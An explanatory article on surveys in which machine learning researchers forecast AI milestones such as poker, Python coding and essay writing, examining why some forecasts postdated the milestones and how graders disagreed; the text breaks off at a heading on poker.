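# AI milestones that researchers forecast years away after they had already been achieved

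## How the surveys asked researchers to date AI milestones

Researchers have surveyed AI experts about the arrival of human-level AI since at least 1972. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues counted 19 such surveys in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Nobody can score those answers until human-level AI arrives. Since 2016, four large surveys have also asked when AI will reach narrower milestones, such as folding laundry as fast as a clothing store employee, writing a simple sorting program, and playing poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker. Many of the forecast dates were only a few years away, so anyone can compare them with what AI systems went on to do.

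Some forecasts gave future dates for tasks that an AI system had arguably already done. In July 2019, researchers at Facebook and Carnegie Mellon published Pluribus, a program that beat top players at Texas hold 'em. Three years later, the median respondent in a survey of AI researchers still did not expect AI to reach the World Series of Poker milestone until 2027, according to Scott Alexander's essay *Through a Glass Darkly* (*Asterisk*, 2023).

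Deciding whether a system has met a milestone takes judgment, and graders do not always agree. Zhang and colleagues count their milestone on Atari games as met in March 2020, while Alexander, grading a slightly different wording in 2023, leaves open whether it has been met. Any explanation of the late forecasts also depends on what respondents were shown and how the survey teams combined hundreds of replies into one year per task.

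### Four surveys of conference authors

Three of the surveys form a series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran with collaborators in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues ran a follow-up to the 2016 survey. All the teams recruited by emailing people who had recently published in leading machine learning venues.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the 2016 survey, which invited 1,634 authors from the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two of the field's main conferences. Of these, 352 took part. Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers from the same two conferences (NIPS had by then become NeurIPS) and received 524 responses. They were left with 296 after excluding 214 people who had skipped the forecasting questions and 14 who had given probabilities that did not rise over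 time or text instead of numbers. In 2022, 738 of about 4,271 authors responded, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). Of those, 536 finished the survey, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the journal paper on the last two rounds. For 2023, the team expanded from two venues to six and offered each respondent $50, and 2,778 people responded.

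| Survey | Responses collected | Authors contacted | Responses | Milestones | Respondents dated the point when a task would be |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 3 May to 28 June 2016 | 1,634 | 352 (21%) | 32 | feasible |
| Zhang and colleagues | 16 September to 13 October 2019; corrected form 10 to 14 March 2020 | 2,652 | 524 (20%), 296 analysed | 22 | achieved and made public |
| ESPAI 2022 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | about 4,271 | 738 (17%) | 32 | feasible |
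| ESPAI 2023 | October 2023 | 18,459 working addresses | 2,778 (15%) | 39 | feasible |

Response rates this low can bias a sample. Grace and colleagues compared samples of respondents and non-respondents to the 2023 survey, and found that researchers working in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average author. Zhang and colleagues also found that academics were overrepresented in 2019. If industry researchers follow the newest systems more closely than academics do, the samples slightly overrepresent less informed researchers. Expanding from two venues to six seems to have mattered less. On the poker and Python items, forecasts by authors from the two original conferences and the four new venues differed by about half a year.

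Each respondent saw only part of the list of milestones. In 2023, the software picked four tasks at random for each person, so each task received about 250 forecasts. In 2019, each person dated three milestones, and each milestone received 36.5 forecasts on average. In 2016, some milestones received as few as 24. One or two people can shift the median of so few forecasts, so the 2016 and 2019 figures for individual milestones are considerably less reliable than the surveys' total sample sizes suggest.

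The forms were also quick to complete. According to its opening page, the 2022 AI Impacts questionnaire took around 15 minutes, including many questions besides the milestones, which left little time to look anything up. The page asked only for "current best guesses".

Newer expert panels answered different questions. Respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), for instance, estimated when a model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. Their answers do not add to the record of forecasts about poker or sorting programs.

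### What counted as reaching a milestone

ESPAI respondents forecast when a task would be feasible, not when somebody would perform it. A task counted as feasible once any of the labs with the most resources "could implement it in less than a year" if it chose to.

Once a system has done a task, the task is feasible, since a rich lab could presumably repeat the work within a year, so the correct answer is zero years. A task can also be feasible before anyone has tried it. If a lab first demonstrates an ability in the spring, after six months of work, the ability was already feasible the previous autumn. A forecast that falls after the first demonstration is therefore late by at least the time between the two, and perhaps by more.

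The definition is hard for outsiders to check because they would have to know what the best laboratories could have built but did not. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked respondents instead when a milestone would be "achieved and made public", and adjusted some descriptions to fit. The 2019 version requires the pop song to reach the US Top 40, not just be good enough to do so as in the ESPAI item. It also changes the history essay from a high-school assignment to ten pages for a college class.

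These changes make the 2019 results hard to compare with the others. Since a task cannot be achieved before it is feasible, a date forecast in the 2019 survey that is earlier than the 2016 survey's date for the same task suggests that opinion had changed. A later date could mean that respondents had become more pessimistic, or only that they allowed some years for a lab to attempt the task.

### Why finished tasks stayed on the list

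AI Impacts reused all 32 tasks from its 2016 survey in 2022 and 2023 so that it could track opinion on a fixed set of questions over seven years. The tasks cover games, translation, image recognition, robotics, mathematics, writing and programming. Grace and colleagues say they included every task from 2016 whether or not they would judge it already achieved. As a result, some respondents had to date a task that, at least in some graders' view, had already been achieved, with no indication of this in its description. Respondents could enter zero for such a task, and Alexander reports that a few did.

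The team made only minor edits to the milestone descriptions between 2016 and 2022 to keep them accurate, according to the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). One milestone is a system that learns to sort lists much longer than any it trained on. In 2016 its background note said that Neural Turing Machines, an early design for networks with a memory, "have not been able to do this"; by 2022 the note limited that claim to the *original* Neural Turing Machines. In 2023 the note on recognising an object from a single picture still said that deep networks "currently" often need hundreds of examples, and cited papers from 2015.

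Zhang and colleagues took the opposite course with poker. Pluribus had appeared two months before their survey opened, so they left the item out.

For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts added seven tasks to the previous 32, including building a website that takes payments and fine-tuning a language model. The preprint states that respondents expected all but four of the 39 tasks to be feasible within ten years, but it lists six exceptions. The 2025 journal version corrects the count to six: writing a machine learning paper, replicating one, wiring a house, proving publishable theorems, solving a famous open problem in mathematics, and working out the equations that govern a virtual world. The other 33 tasks, all forecast within ten years, included the tasks AI had already achieved.

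### Two ways of asking for a date

Half of the ESPAI respondents were given the fixed-probabilities framing, in which they estimated how many years it would take for each task to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. The other half were given the fixed-years framing, in which they estimated how likely each task was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. (Grace and colleagues give the middle horizon in 2016 as 25 years, while Zhang and colleagues say it was 20.) Software assigned the framings at random, and in the 2022 and 2023 rounds each person kept the same framing throughout.

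Logically, both framings sample the same curve, which is a respondent's rising probability that the task will be feasible by a given date. But the fixed-years framing produces later dates. The largest published gap is for high-level machine intelligence, the point at which machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023, respondents' answers implied a 50% chance of reaching it within 34 years under the fixed-years framing and within 17 years under the fixed-probabilities framing. Grace and colleagues combine answers from both framings in their published results.

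The framings also differ in how well they capture the belief that a task has already been done. A respondent who believes this can write zero three times on the fixed-probabilities form. On the fixed-years form, they would write 100% for all three horizons, but so would someone who is sure the task will take four years. Because the shortest horizon was ten years, the half of ESPAI respondents who received this form could not distinguish "done" from "soon". The 2019 form used by Zhang and colleagues captured the difference better because its horizons were one, five and ten years.

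### How many answers become one year

The simplest summary is the median forecast. Line up the years that respondents gave for a 50% chance, and take the one in the middle. It has a property that matters for finished tasks. Suppose eleven people date a task that a system has already done, and answer

0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10 and 20 years.

Five of the eleven, or 45%, know that the task is done. The median forecast is the sixth answer, four years. If the person who said four had said zero, the median would have been zero. When the median is some years ahead, more than half of the respondents did not answer "already", but the share who did could be anywhere from none to almost half.

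The survey papers mostly report something else, the aggregate forecast. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the steps. The analysts first fit a smooth curve to each person's three points. They use the cumulative gamma distribution, which starts at zero probability today and climbs towards 100%, with one parameter for its shape and another that stretches it along the time axis. The 2016 team chose the two parameters by least squares, making the squared gaps between the curve and the three points as small as possible. The analysts then average the curves. If Fᵢ(t) is person i's probability that the task is feasible within t years, the average over N people is

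F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N,

and the aggregate forecast is the t at which F(t) reaches 50%.

The aggregate can be earlier or later than the median. In the example of the eleven people, suppose each of the six doubters has the simplest gamma curve, Fᵢ(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m), where m is the number of years they gave for a 50% chance. The five who said zero contribute 5/11, or 45%, to the aggregate probability from the first day. The doubters' small early probabilities add the remaining 5% after about ten months, so the aggregate reaches 50% then, compared with a median of four years.

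If five people answer 3, 3, 3, 20 and 50 years, the median is three years. But the average of their probability curves reaches 50% only after nearly six years, because the curves for the two longest answers stay near zero for a long time. Answers of "never" lower the average even more. The analysts kept those answers, entering them in 2022 as the latest year that anyone else had given and in 2023 as 100 million years.

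Every gamma curve equals zero at time zero, whatever its parameters, so three answers of zero years give no basis for choosing one curve over another. An analyst has to replace the zeros with a small positive number before fitting a curve.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to each response, but drew the combined curve from the median shape parameter and the median scale parameter. They preferred this method because outliers affect it less. The choice of method changes the reported forecast. For poker in 2016, Alexander gives a median forecast of 2019, Grace and colleagues give an aggregate of 3.6 years, and Zhang and colleagues, using the same data, give the middle of 2021. The 2017 paper lists its milestone dates in a column headed "median", although the numbers come from the averaged curve.

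A disagreement over the 2022 survey probably has the same cause. One of the 32 tasks is to write short, readable Python code for an algorithm such as quicksort, given a definition of a sorted list and examples of lists being sorted. Alexander reports that respondents expected this in 2025, but the careers organisation 80,000 Hours gives their answer as around 2027 in *Shrinking AGI timelines* (2025).

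Alexander says he uses the respondents' median prediction. The raw answers were available, and a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI* consulted the 2022 dataset directly because the published summary left out the milestones. 80,000 Hours reproduces a chart from the 2024 preprint and uses the phrase "median estimates" in the caption, but the dates in that chart are aggregate forecasts. A minority of very late answers, like those of the two pessimists above, could easily push the aggregate two years past the median.

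The method alone can produce a gap of this size, as the 2016 answers on the same task show, although in the other direction. Alexander's median for those answers is 2026, while the averaged curve of Grace and colleagues crosses 50% after 8.2 years, in 2024.

This makes aggregation the likely explanation, though it isn't proven. Grace and colleagues plot the 2022 aggregate for Python but don't print its value, so "around 2027" appears to have been read from a chart. The question framings may also contribute. Only respondents given the fixed-probabilities form named a year for a 50% chance, and if Alexander's median uses only their answers, that framing would have made his date earlier. On either figure, respondents in 2022 expected the task to be achieved in about three to five years, while Alexander judges that it was achieved in 2021.

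## Which forecasts came after the milestone had arguably been reached

Alexander judges that AI had done three tasks before the 2022 survey opened. He dates playing poker to 2019, and writing Python code and grouping images of unfamiliar objects to 2021. The median respondent in 2022 expected poker in 2027 and the other two in 2025. If he is right, researchers predicted that these tasks were three to five years away when programs had already done them one to three years earlier.

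The case for including several other tasks on this list is weaker. The list grew in October 2023, when AI Impacts asked researchers about the same tasks again after the release of ChatGPT and then GPT-4, a stronger language model.

### How the pattern came to light

The discovery was a by-product of a check on the accuracy of the 2016 survey's forecasts. In February 2023, Patrick Levermore of the think tank Rethink Priorities graded all 32 milestones for *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (2023). He judged that AI had met 10 of them and estimated that the survey's median forecasts had implied about nine.

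Levermore also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The 2016 forecasts scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.26 if every date had been 1.5 times as far away, and 0.29 if every date had been 1.5 times as close. When he randomly shuffled the forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31. This suggests the 2016 respondents had some sense of which tasks AI would achieve first, though he tried only one shuffle.

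On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter who was running a similar check agreed with the post about 2016, but found in the raw 2022 data that respondents still put several milestones about five years away. ChatGPT had reached some of these within months, and he thought AI had clearly reached at least one before the survey went out. He had commented by 3 March 2023, when the post's author changed two verdicts in response.

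The commenter was almost certainly Alexander, since a reply calls him Scott. His essay in *Asterisk* therefore expands on the forum comment and does not confirm it independently. The post's author came closer to confirming it when he replied, after a quick look at the 2022 data, that many milestones he counted as met before the survey still had medians above zero. His reading was rough, since he put the median for open-ended factual questions at about three years and Alexander's table has five.

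### Nine early milestones

Alexander reports that all three of his judges agreed that Pluribus had met the poker milestone. He compared the dates of achievement with the 2022 survey's median forecasts and found that nine milestones had come earlier than forecast and none on time or late. Of the nine, only poker, image grouping and Python came before the survey. He credits five more to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a few months after the survey closed, and dates the ninth, a high-school history essay, to 2023.

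The tally of nine early milestones and no late ones is less one-sided than it looks, because no milestone could yet have come late when Alexander was writing in 2023. The earliest of the 32 median forecasts was 2024, for the video game Angry Birds.

He also found that eight of the nine fell outside the respondents' 90% range. This is strictly an 80% range, since it runs from the date by which respondents gave a milestone a 10% chance of being achieved to the date by which they gave it a 90% chance. The eight arrived before their 10% dates. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones would ever have arrived that early, but eight did so within about a year.

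Those eight errors are not independent, however. ChatGPT accounts for five of the nine early milestones, so a single unexpected release may explain most of the misses. Any task that AI had already done also falls outside the range automatically, unless respondents put even their 10% date at zero years, so up to three of the eight repeat what the medians for poker, images and Python already show.

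The 2022 respondents were also poor at predicting which tasks AI would solve first. Alexander gives a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between how soon they expected AI to solve a task and whether it had done so (1 would be perfect agreement). They expected AI to solve Angry Birds first, but it had still not beaten the best players when he wrote.

### The cases and their dates

The table below lists every milestone that at least one grader counts as met before October 2023. The 2016 and 2022 columns give Alexander's median forecasts. The 2023 column gives aggregate forecasts, so small differences between it and the other two mean little.

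Grace and colleagues plot the 2023 aggregate forecasts in order of date but don't print a year for most tasks. They say respondents expected AI to be able to fine-tune a language model by 2028. The table uses "by 2028" for tasks that come before fine-tuning in that order, and "by 2033" for tasks that come after it but still fall within ten years of the survey.

| Milestone | Year met | Who counts it as met | First ESPAI round afterwards | 2016 median | 2022 median | 2023 aggregate |
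|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | Alexander, Levermore | 2022 | 2019 | 2027 | by 2028 |
| Group images of unseen objects | 2021 | Alexander, Levermore | 2022 | 2020.5 | 2025 | by 2028 |
| Write Python code for quicksort | 2021 | Alexander, Levermore | 2022 | 2026 | 2025 | by 2028 |
| Learn to sort very long lists | 2022 | Alexander, Levermore | 2023 | 2021 | 2027 | by 2033 |
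| Answer factoid questions | 2022 | Alexander, Levermore | 2023 | 2021 | 2026.5 | by 2028 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2022 | Alexander, Levermore | 2023 | 2026 | 2027 | by 2028 |
| Answer questions with no definite answer | 2022 | Alexander, Levermore | 2023 | 2026 | 2032 | by 2028 |
| Explain moves in a computer game | 2022 | Alexander, Levermore | 2023 | 2026 | 2031 | by 2033 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | Alexander | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 | by 2028 |
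| *Only under some verdicts:* build a 3D scene from video | 2021 | Levermore; Alexander in one of two tables | 2022 | 2026 | 2027 | by 2033 |
| *Only under some verdicts:* transcribe speech | 2022 | Levermore; Alexander in one of two tables | 2023 | 2026 | 2027 | by 2028 |
| *Only under some verdicts:* beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2020 | Zhang and colleagues, for a slightly different wording | 2022 | 2026 | 2027 | by 2033 |

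The 2016 survey predates all of these milestones, the earliest of which was reached in 2019. Its median forecast for poker was exactly right, but the median in the 2022 survey was eight years later, even though Pluribus had played its matches between the two surveys. The median for Python moved one year closer from 2016 to 2022, but it was still four years after the date on which Alexander counts the task as done.

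### The same tasks in October 2023

By the time of the 2023 survey, ChatGPT had been public for almost a year and GPT-4 for seven months. Alexander judged that all nine milestones had been reached by then, compared with three at the time of the 2022 survey.

Respondents expected most of these milestones sooner than other tasks. Of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey, simple Python code had the earliest aggregate forecast, followed by the history essay. Factoid questions came fourth, poker fifth, open-ended questions eighth, image grouping tenth and questions with no definite answer twelfth. But sorting long lists came 23rd, and explaining game moves 28th.

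Every fitted curve starts at zero, so an aggregate forecast alone cannot show that respondents thought a task was unfinished. The raw answers are more informative. Grace and colleagues compared how many years respondents given the fixed-probabilities framing in 2022 and 2023 expected it to take to reach a 50% chance of each milestone. They used trimmed means, which are averages that leave out the most extreme answers at both ends.

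| Milestone | Median wait in 2022 (years) | Fall in the trimmed mean wait by 2023 (years) | 95% interval for the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | 5 | 1.0 | −1.4 to 3.5 |
| Grouping images | 3 | 0.2 | −1.8 to 2.3 |
| Python code | 3 | 2.5 | −0.7 to 5.7 |
| Sorting long lists | 5 | 0.9 | −2.1 to 3.8 |
| Factoid questions | 4.5 | 1.6 | −1.1 to 4.3 |
| Open-ended questions | 5 | 2.3 | 0.2 to 4.3 |
| Questions with no definite answer | 10 | 5.0 | 1.1 to 8.9 |
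| Explaining game moves | 9 | 1.8 | −1.3 to 4.8 |
| History essay | 3 | 1.2 | −0.2 to 2.7 |

The two surveys were fourteen months apart, so people who kept to the same calendar date would have shortened their wait by a little over a year. The wait for poker fell by about that much, so the expected date hardly changed. The aggregate forecasts, which include both framings, are consistent with this. Respondents put 21 of the 32 repeated tasks earlier than in 2022 and 11 later, and the 11 include poker, image grouping, list sorting and the history essay.

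Subtracting the fall from the 2022 median gives a rough estimate of the wait that remained in 2023, because the fall was calculated from trimmed means rather than medians. For poker, a median of five years minus a fall of one year leaves about four years. Even a fall of 3.5 years, the top of the interval, would leave more than a year. About three years remain for image grouping and about seven for explaining game moves. A typical respondent in 2023 probably still regarded these three tasks as unfinished.

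The median wait forecast for the Python task fell by about 2.5 years, from three years, so the typical answer may have come close to "already", but the interval is too wide to tell. Of the nine tasks, only answering open-ended questions and answering questions with no definite answer show a fall too large to attribute to chance. ChatGPT had let anyone with a browser try both, but the history essay was just as easy to try, and its forecast barely changed.

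AI Impacts has since run a 2024 round, which it announced in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but the announcement gives no dates for individual tasks.

### How the list changes with the grader

Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts, a co-author of the 2022 survey, argued that language models don't meet the Python milestone because its description limits what the system may be given. Without Python, only poker and image grouping remain on the list for that survey.

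The number of milestones met before the 2022 survey rises to four if one follows another of Alexander's tables, which would add the 3D scene to poker, images and Python. Beside the 2016 forecasts, he dates the 3D scene to 2021 and speech transcription to 2022. Beside the 2022 forecasts, he marks both as not yet met, and he doesn't explain the change. His count of nine early milestones is based on the second set of verdicts; the first would make it eleven. Levermore counts both tasks as met, although he describes the 3D task as generating video from a photograph, while the survey's version starts from a video.

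Atari would be a fifth case, but a weak one, because both Alexander and Levermore mark the ESPAI version as not met.

The largest count for 2022 comes from taking "feasible" literally. Levermore reasoned that if labs had publicly done a task by February 2023, it must have been feasible a year earlier. On that reading, all ten milestones he counts as met were feasible by early 2022, and the correct answer to each of them that summer was zero years. This follows the survey's definition, but to answer correctly, respondents would have had to know what labs could build and had not yet released. The longer list is therefore weaker evidence that researchers had missed published results than the poker milestone is, because Pluribus had been public for three years.

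The graders agree more closely about October 2023. Adding the 3D scene and transcription to Alexander's nine tasks gives eleven. Levermore counted ten, leaving out the history essay, but he later commented that GPT-4 probably meets that milestone too, and adding it gives the same eleven tasks. Counting Atari would make twelve, while dropping Python from Alexander's nine would leave eight. Levermore's 90% range for the number met by February 2023 is 7 to 15. Even seven would mean that AI had already done more than a fifth of the 32 repeated tasks when researchers were asked to date them again that October.

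## The view that the milestones had not been met as worded

Each of those counts depends on how the grader read the milestone descriptions. A stricter reader could argue that AI systems had done things that resembled the milestones but not the tasks as described, so it was sensible for the researchers to forecast them a few years ahead.

### The case for a strict reading

Respondents saw a full description of each task, but most people who read about their forecasts see only a short label that leaves out some of the conditions. Without those conditions, a three-year forecast that would otherwise look reasonable can look absurd. Alexander lists one task as transcribing speech in a variety of accents as well as a human, but in the full description the speech also comes from a noisy environment. He lists another as grouping previously unknown objects into classes. In the 2019 wording, the system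 must first train on labelled images of completely different classes, and the new classes should resemble those of ImageNet, a standard image collection.

Many descriptions also contain the words "all", "any" or "most". In Zhang and colleagues' versions, an Atari system must outperform professional testers on all Atari games, and a translation system must cope with most types of text in most popular languages. A system that explains its moves must do so for any computer game that a machine can play well. Someone who reads the game descriptions literally can answer "not yet" if the system fails on a single game.

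The best evidence for this view is a paper by Zhang and colleagues dated 10 June 2022, two days before AI Impacts began collecting answers for its 2022 survey. They wrote that two milestones had been achieved since 2016, poker and Atari. Two of them, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, had also co-written the paper on the 2016 survey, so they knew the questions well. Their list did not include writing the Python code or grouping the images, so a respondent who believed that June that AI could not yet do one of these tasks would have been in line with it.

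Stein-Perlman went further, saying in the comments on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI* that he strongly believed the Python milestone had not been met. The Python forecasts therefore have some support from people close to the surveys, although leaving a task off a list is weaker support than saying it has not been met.

### Why graders disagree

Some disputes arise because a demonstration covered less than the milestone's description does. Levermore at first marked explaining game moves as unmet. He changed his mind after ChatGPT explained its moves in a game of Scrabble and described ten seconds of Atari play that he had asked it to imagine. This is weak evidence for a task that covers every game that machines play well, and the Atari test involved no real moves. The Python dispute is similar. The language models had trained on public code that included quicksort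 programs, and Stein-Perlman thought this gave them more help than the description allows.

Other disputes are about which humans the system has to match. Depending on the milestone, these are typical people, professional testers or the best players in the world, and graders mix them up. The forum commenter who was almost certainly Alexander planned to count the transcription milestone as unmet because AI still fell short of the best human transcribers. Levermore pointed out that the description says "a typical human", and the commenter replied that he had misremembered it. Levermore had himself counted the milestone for StarCraft, a strategy game, as met, but withdrew this after deciding that "the best human players" meant the very best and not professionals in general.

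Zhang and colleagues thought that language models might already be able to write the history essay, answer factoid questions and read a passage aloud like a voice actor, but knew of no one who had tried recent models on these tasks. Levermore judged the essay milestone unmet for a similar reason, arguing that if ChatGPT had written an entire essay that earned a high mark, somebody would have publicised it by then. According to the LessWrong copy of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, he also sent a ChatGPT essay to a friend who teaches history, and she gave it 5 out of 9. This is a strong pass for a British pupil of 14 to 16, but not the "high grades" that the milestone requires.

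The last kind of dispute is over whether a milestone counts as met when it is feasible or only when someone has done it. One forum reader argued that DeepMind's StarCraft program had played under speed limits that a lab could simply remove, and that either verdict was reasonable depending on how strictly one defines "feasible". Graders who look for a public victory over the best players will mark StarCraft as unmet, even if a lab could have achieved one.

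### Three gradings compared

Three sources judged whether the 2016 milestones had been met. Levermore (2023) counted a milestone as met if an AI system had publicly passed it by February 2023. Alexander published two sets of verdicts in June 2023. Zhang and colleagues counted milestones that had been achieved and made public by 1 January 2022.

| Milestone | Levermore | Alexander, beside the 2016 forecasts | Alexander, beside the 2022 forecasts | Zhang and colleagues |
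|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | met | 2019 | 2019 | met |
| All Atari games | not met | not met | not met | met |
| Grouping images | met | 2021 | 2021 | not listed |
| Python code | met | 2021 | 2021 | not listed |
| 3D scene from video | met | 2021 | not met | not listed |
| Transcribing speech | met | 2022 | not met | not listed |
| Sorting long lists | met | 2022 | 2022 | not listed |
| Three question-answering tasks | met | 2022 | 2022 | not listed |
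| Explaining game moves | met | 2022 | 2022 | not listed |
| History essay | not met | 2023 | 2023 | not listed |
| **Total met, out of 32** | **10** | **11** | **9** | **2** |

None of them counts any of the other 20 milestones as met.

The counts of two and eleven differ mostly because of dates. Alexander dates seven of the eleven milestones in his longer list to 2022 or 2023, after Zhang and colleagues had stopped counting. By the start of 2022, he has at most four: poker, image grouping, Python and the 3D scene. Levermore doesn't date individual milestones, so it is unclear how many he would have counted by then.

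Even at the same date, though, the lists have only poker in common. Zhang and colleagues had asked about both Python and image grouping in 2019, so they knew the tasks, but they don't explain why neither is on their list. They calculated that the 2016 forecasts implied 3.92 milestones by January 2022, with a 95% interval from 1 to 7. Their count of two is within this range, and adding Python and image grouping would make four, which is closer to the estimate. The forecasts look acceptable under both gradings, so the total can't show which is right.

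The team with the shortest list is the most lenient on Atari. Alexander's label refers to the best human players, a higher standard than the professional testers in the description, which may have made him stricter. That can't be the whole explanation, because Levermore's label refers to professionals and he also marks the task as unmet.

The disagreement over the history essay has largely gone away. When the commenter suggested that Microsoft's new Bing chatbot could write a good enough essay, Levermore agreed, but he left his published verdict unchanged because he considered the chatbot too late for his February cut-off.

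Levermore and Alexander agree on 31 of the 32 milestones if one uses Alexander's longer list. They had discussed their verdicts, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent judgments would be. In his first comment, Alexander disagreed with five of Levermore's verdicts: transcription, translation, StarCraft, the essay and explaining game moves. Levermore then changed his mind about StarCraft and game moves, and Alexander wrote that he now agreed with all of Levermore's verdicts, though he was least sure about translation. Before this exchange, they disagreed about five of the 13 milestones that at least one of them had counted as met.

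These changes left Levermore's total at ten. The version of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* on the AI Impacts blog, which predates the exchange, already lists ten milestones as met. StarCraft was then removed from the list and explaining game moves was added.

Some of the remaining verdicts had received little checking. Stein-Perlman deferred to Levermore on sorting long lists, and Levermore said nobody had tried to find faults in his reasoning about that milestone. Levermore rejected translation partly because three bilingual friends thought they translated web pages better than AI did. He describes his verdicts as somewhat subjective and the post as quickly written, and his range of 7 to 15 milestones reflects this.

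### Alexander's unnamed judges

Alexander doesn't say who his judges were, how they settled disagreements or whether they worked separately.

His tables may disagree about the 3D scene and transcription because the first gives his own verdicts and the later ones give the judges' decisions. He introduces the first table as his own attempt at grading and mentions judges only when he discusses the 2022 forecasts.

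A simple misprint is unlikely, because he relies on both versions in his text. He writes that the 2016 respondents were too early on six milestones and too late on six. The number that arrived before their 2016 median dates is six only if it includes the 3D scene and transcription. He leaves both out of his count of nine for the 2022 forecasts. A third table, on how far the forecasts moved between the surveys, also marks both as unmet.

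The later tables may also preserve verdicts from an earlier draft. This would fit transcription, which the commenter had planned to reject before Levermore corrected him. It fits the other milestones less well, because neither he nor Levermore raised the 3D scene in their exchange, and translation, which he had planned to accept, is marked unmet in all three tables.

Alexander, Levermore and Stein-Perlman are the obvious candidates for the three judges, since they all discussed the verdicts on the forum, but their known opinions don't match the later tables under a majority or unanimity rule. A majority vote would have passed transcription, which Levermore and the commenter had both accepted, but the tables show that it failed. A unanimity rule would have failed Python, because Stein-Perlman objected, but the tables show that it passed. Unless somebody changed his mind, the judges were other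 people or used a more complicated rule.

Poker is the only milestone on which Alexander says the judges were unanimous. For the others, a reader can't tell whether the verdict represents three independent opinions or one.

### "Feasible" is a looser test than "done"

Anyone who reads the task descriptions strictly should read the rest of the question strictly too. ESPAI respondents had to estimate when a rich lab could build a system to do the task within a year, not when someone would first demonstrate one.

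This makes their forecasts harder to defend. In 2022 the median forecast for Python was 2025. That forecast is justified only if a rich lab that started work in the summer of 2022 would have failed to produce a system meeting the full description by the summer of 2023, and a lab that started a year later would probably have had to fail as well. The lack of such a system in the summer of 2022 is not enough. For poker, with a median of 2027, labs starting in 2023, 2024 and 2025 would all have to fail within a year.

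A count of public demonstrations is therefore a minimum for the number of feasible tasks. Levermore thinks his count is probably too low because he made no allowance for tasks that labs had not tried or had not announced. Zhang and colleagues' count of two misses more, because they included only public achievements and stopped counting earlier.

The looser test settles some of the disputes. If a task was undone only because nobody had tested an existing model on it, it was already feasible. Small differences in dates also stop mattering. If GPT-4 met the essay milestone in March 2023, the milestone was feasible by the summer of 2022, whether or not ChatGPT's essays were good enough. A lab might also have closed a small gap in performance, such as on noisy recordings, within a year.

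But it settles little where the milestone's description may require a different kind of system from those already built. If the Python milestone rules out training on existing code, the success of language models that did train on it doesn't show that a lab could have built the required system within a year. Similarly, a program that beats most StarCraft players doesn't show how long a lab would need to build one that beats the best. Someone would have to argue for feasibility separately in each case, and no experiment can now establish what labs could have done in 2022.

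Levermore roughly estimated how many tasks his method had missed after a reader of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI* asked him how many more milestones the top labs could have reached if they had tried. After less than 15 minutes' thought, he put the chance at 40–50% that labs starting a year earlier would have managed two of these four: Angry Birds, folding laundry, beating novices at half of the Atari games after 20 minutes of training, and beating top Go players after training on no more games than a human plays. He put little weight on the estimate. Two more would raise his total from ten to twelve, which would be a modest undercount.

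The argument from "feasible" doesn't apply to the 2019 survey, because Zhang and colleagues used the stricter test, so its milestones should be graded by public results. Graded that way, the survey contains no known case of people forecasting a milestone that had already been achieved. The team had removed poker, and the Atari result was published five to six months after most people had answered.

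### Whether the forecasts fit a strict reading

The strict view assumes that respondents read the questions closely. Later dates in 2019, when the test was harder than in 2016, would suggest that they did. The 2019 dates were earlier for 13 of the 18 tasks that Zhang and colleagues compared, but three years of progress could account for this, so it is weak evidence of how carefully people read.

Among respondents who took part in both surveys, those given the fixed-probabilities framing forecast longer waits in 2019 than in 2016, as would be expected if they had noticed that the test was harder. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.041), but only 41 people in total forecast milestones in both surveys, and a second test on their fitted curves found no significant change. The longer forecasts could also mean that respondents had become more pessimistic.

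The order of the 2022 forecasts is more informative. If strict reading were the main reason for the late dates, respondents should have given the shortest waits for the milestones that are hardest to dispute. Poker is the only milestone that all three gradings count as met, yet the median respondent expected it to take another five years. The median wait was three years for both Python and image grouping, which Zhang and colleagues left off their list. Doubts about the wording could explain many of the Python answers, but they could explain the poker answers only if most respondents had an objection to Pluribus that none of the graders shared.

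## Disputed games: poker, StarCraft, Atari and Angry Birds

A well-informed respondent could have objected that Pluribus had never played a tournament. The ESPAI's full description of the poker task is "Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker", and people win the World Series by outlasting thousands of other entrants. Pluribus played separate hands, each with a fresh stack of chips.

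The other game tasks are disputed for similar reasons. Programs from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had famous results at Go, StarCraft and Atari before 2022, but each task description contains a condition that the program may not have met. Angry Birds has no famous result, although researchers expected AI to succeed at it sooner than at almost any other task on the list.

### Poker

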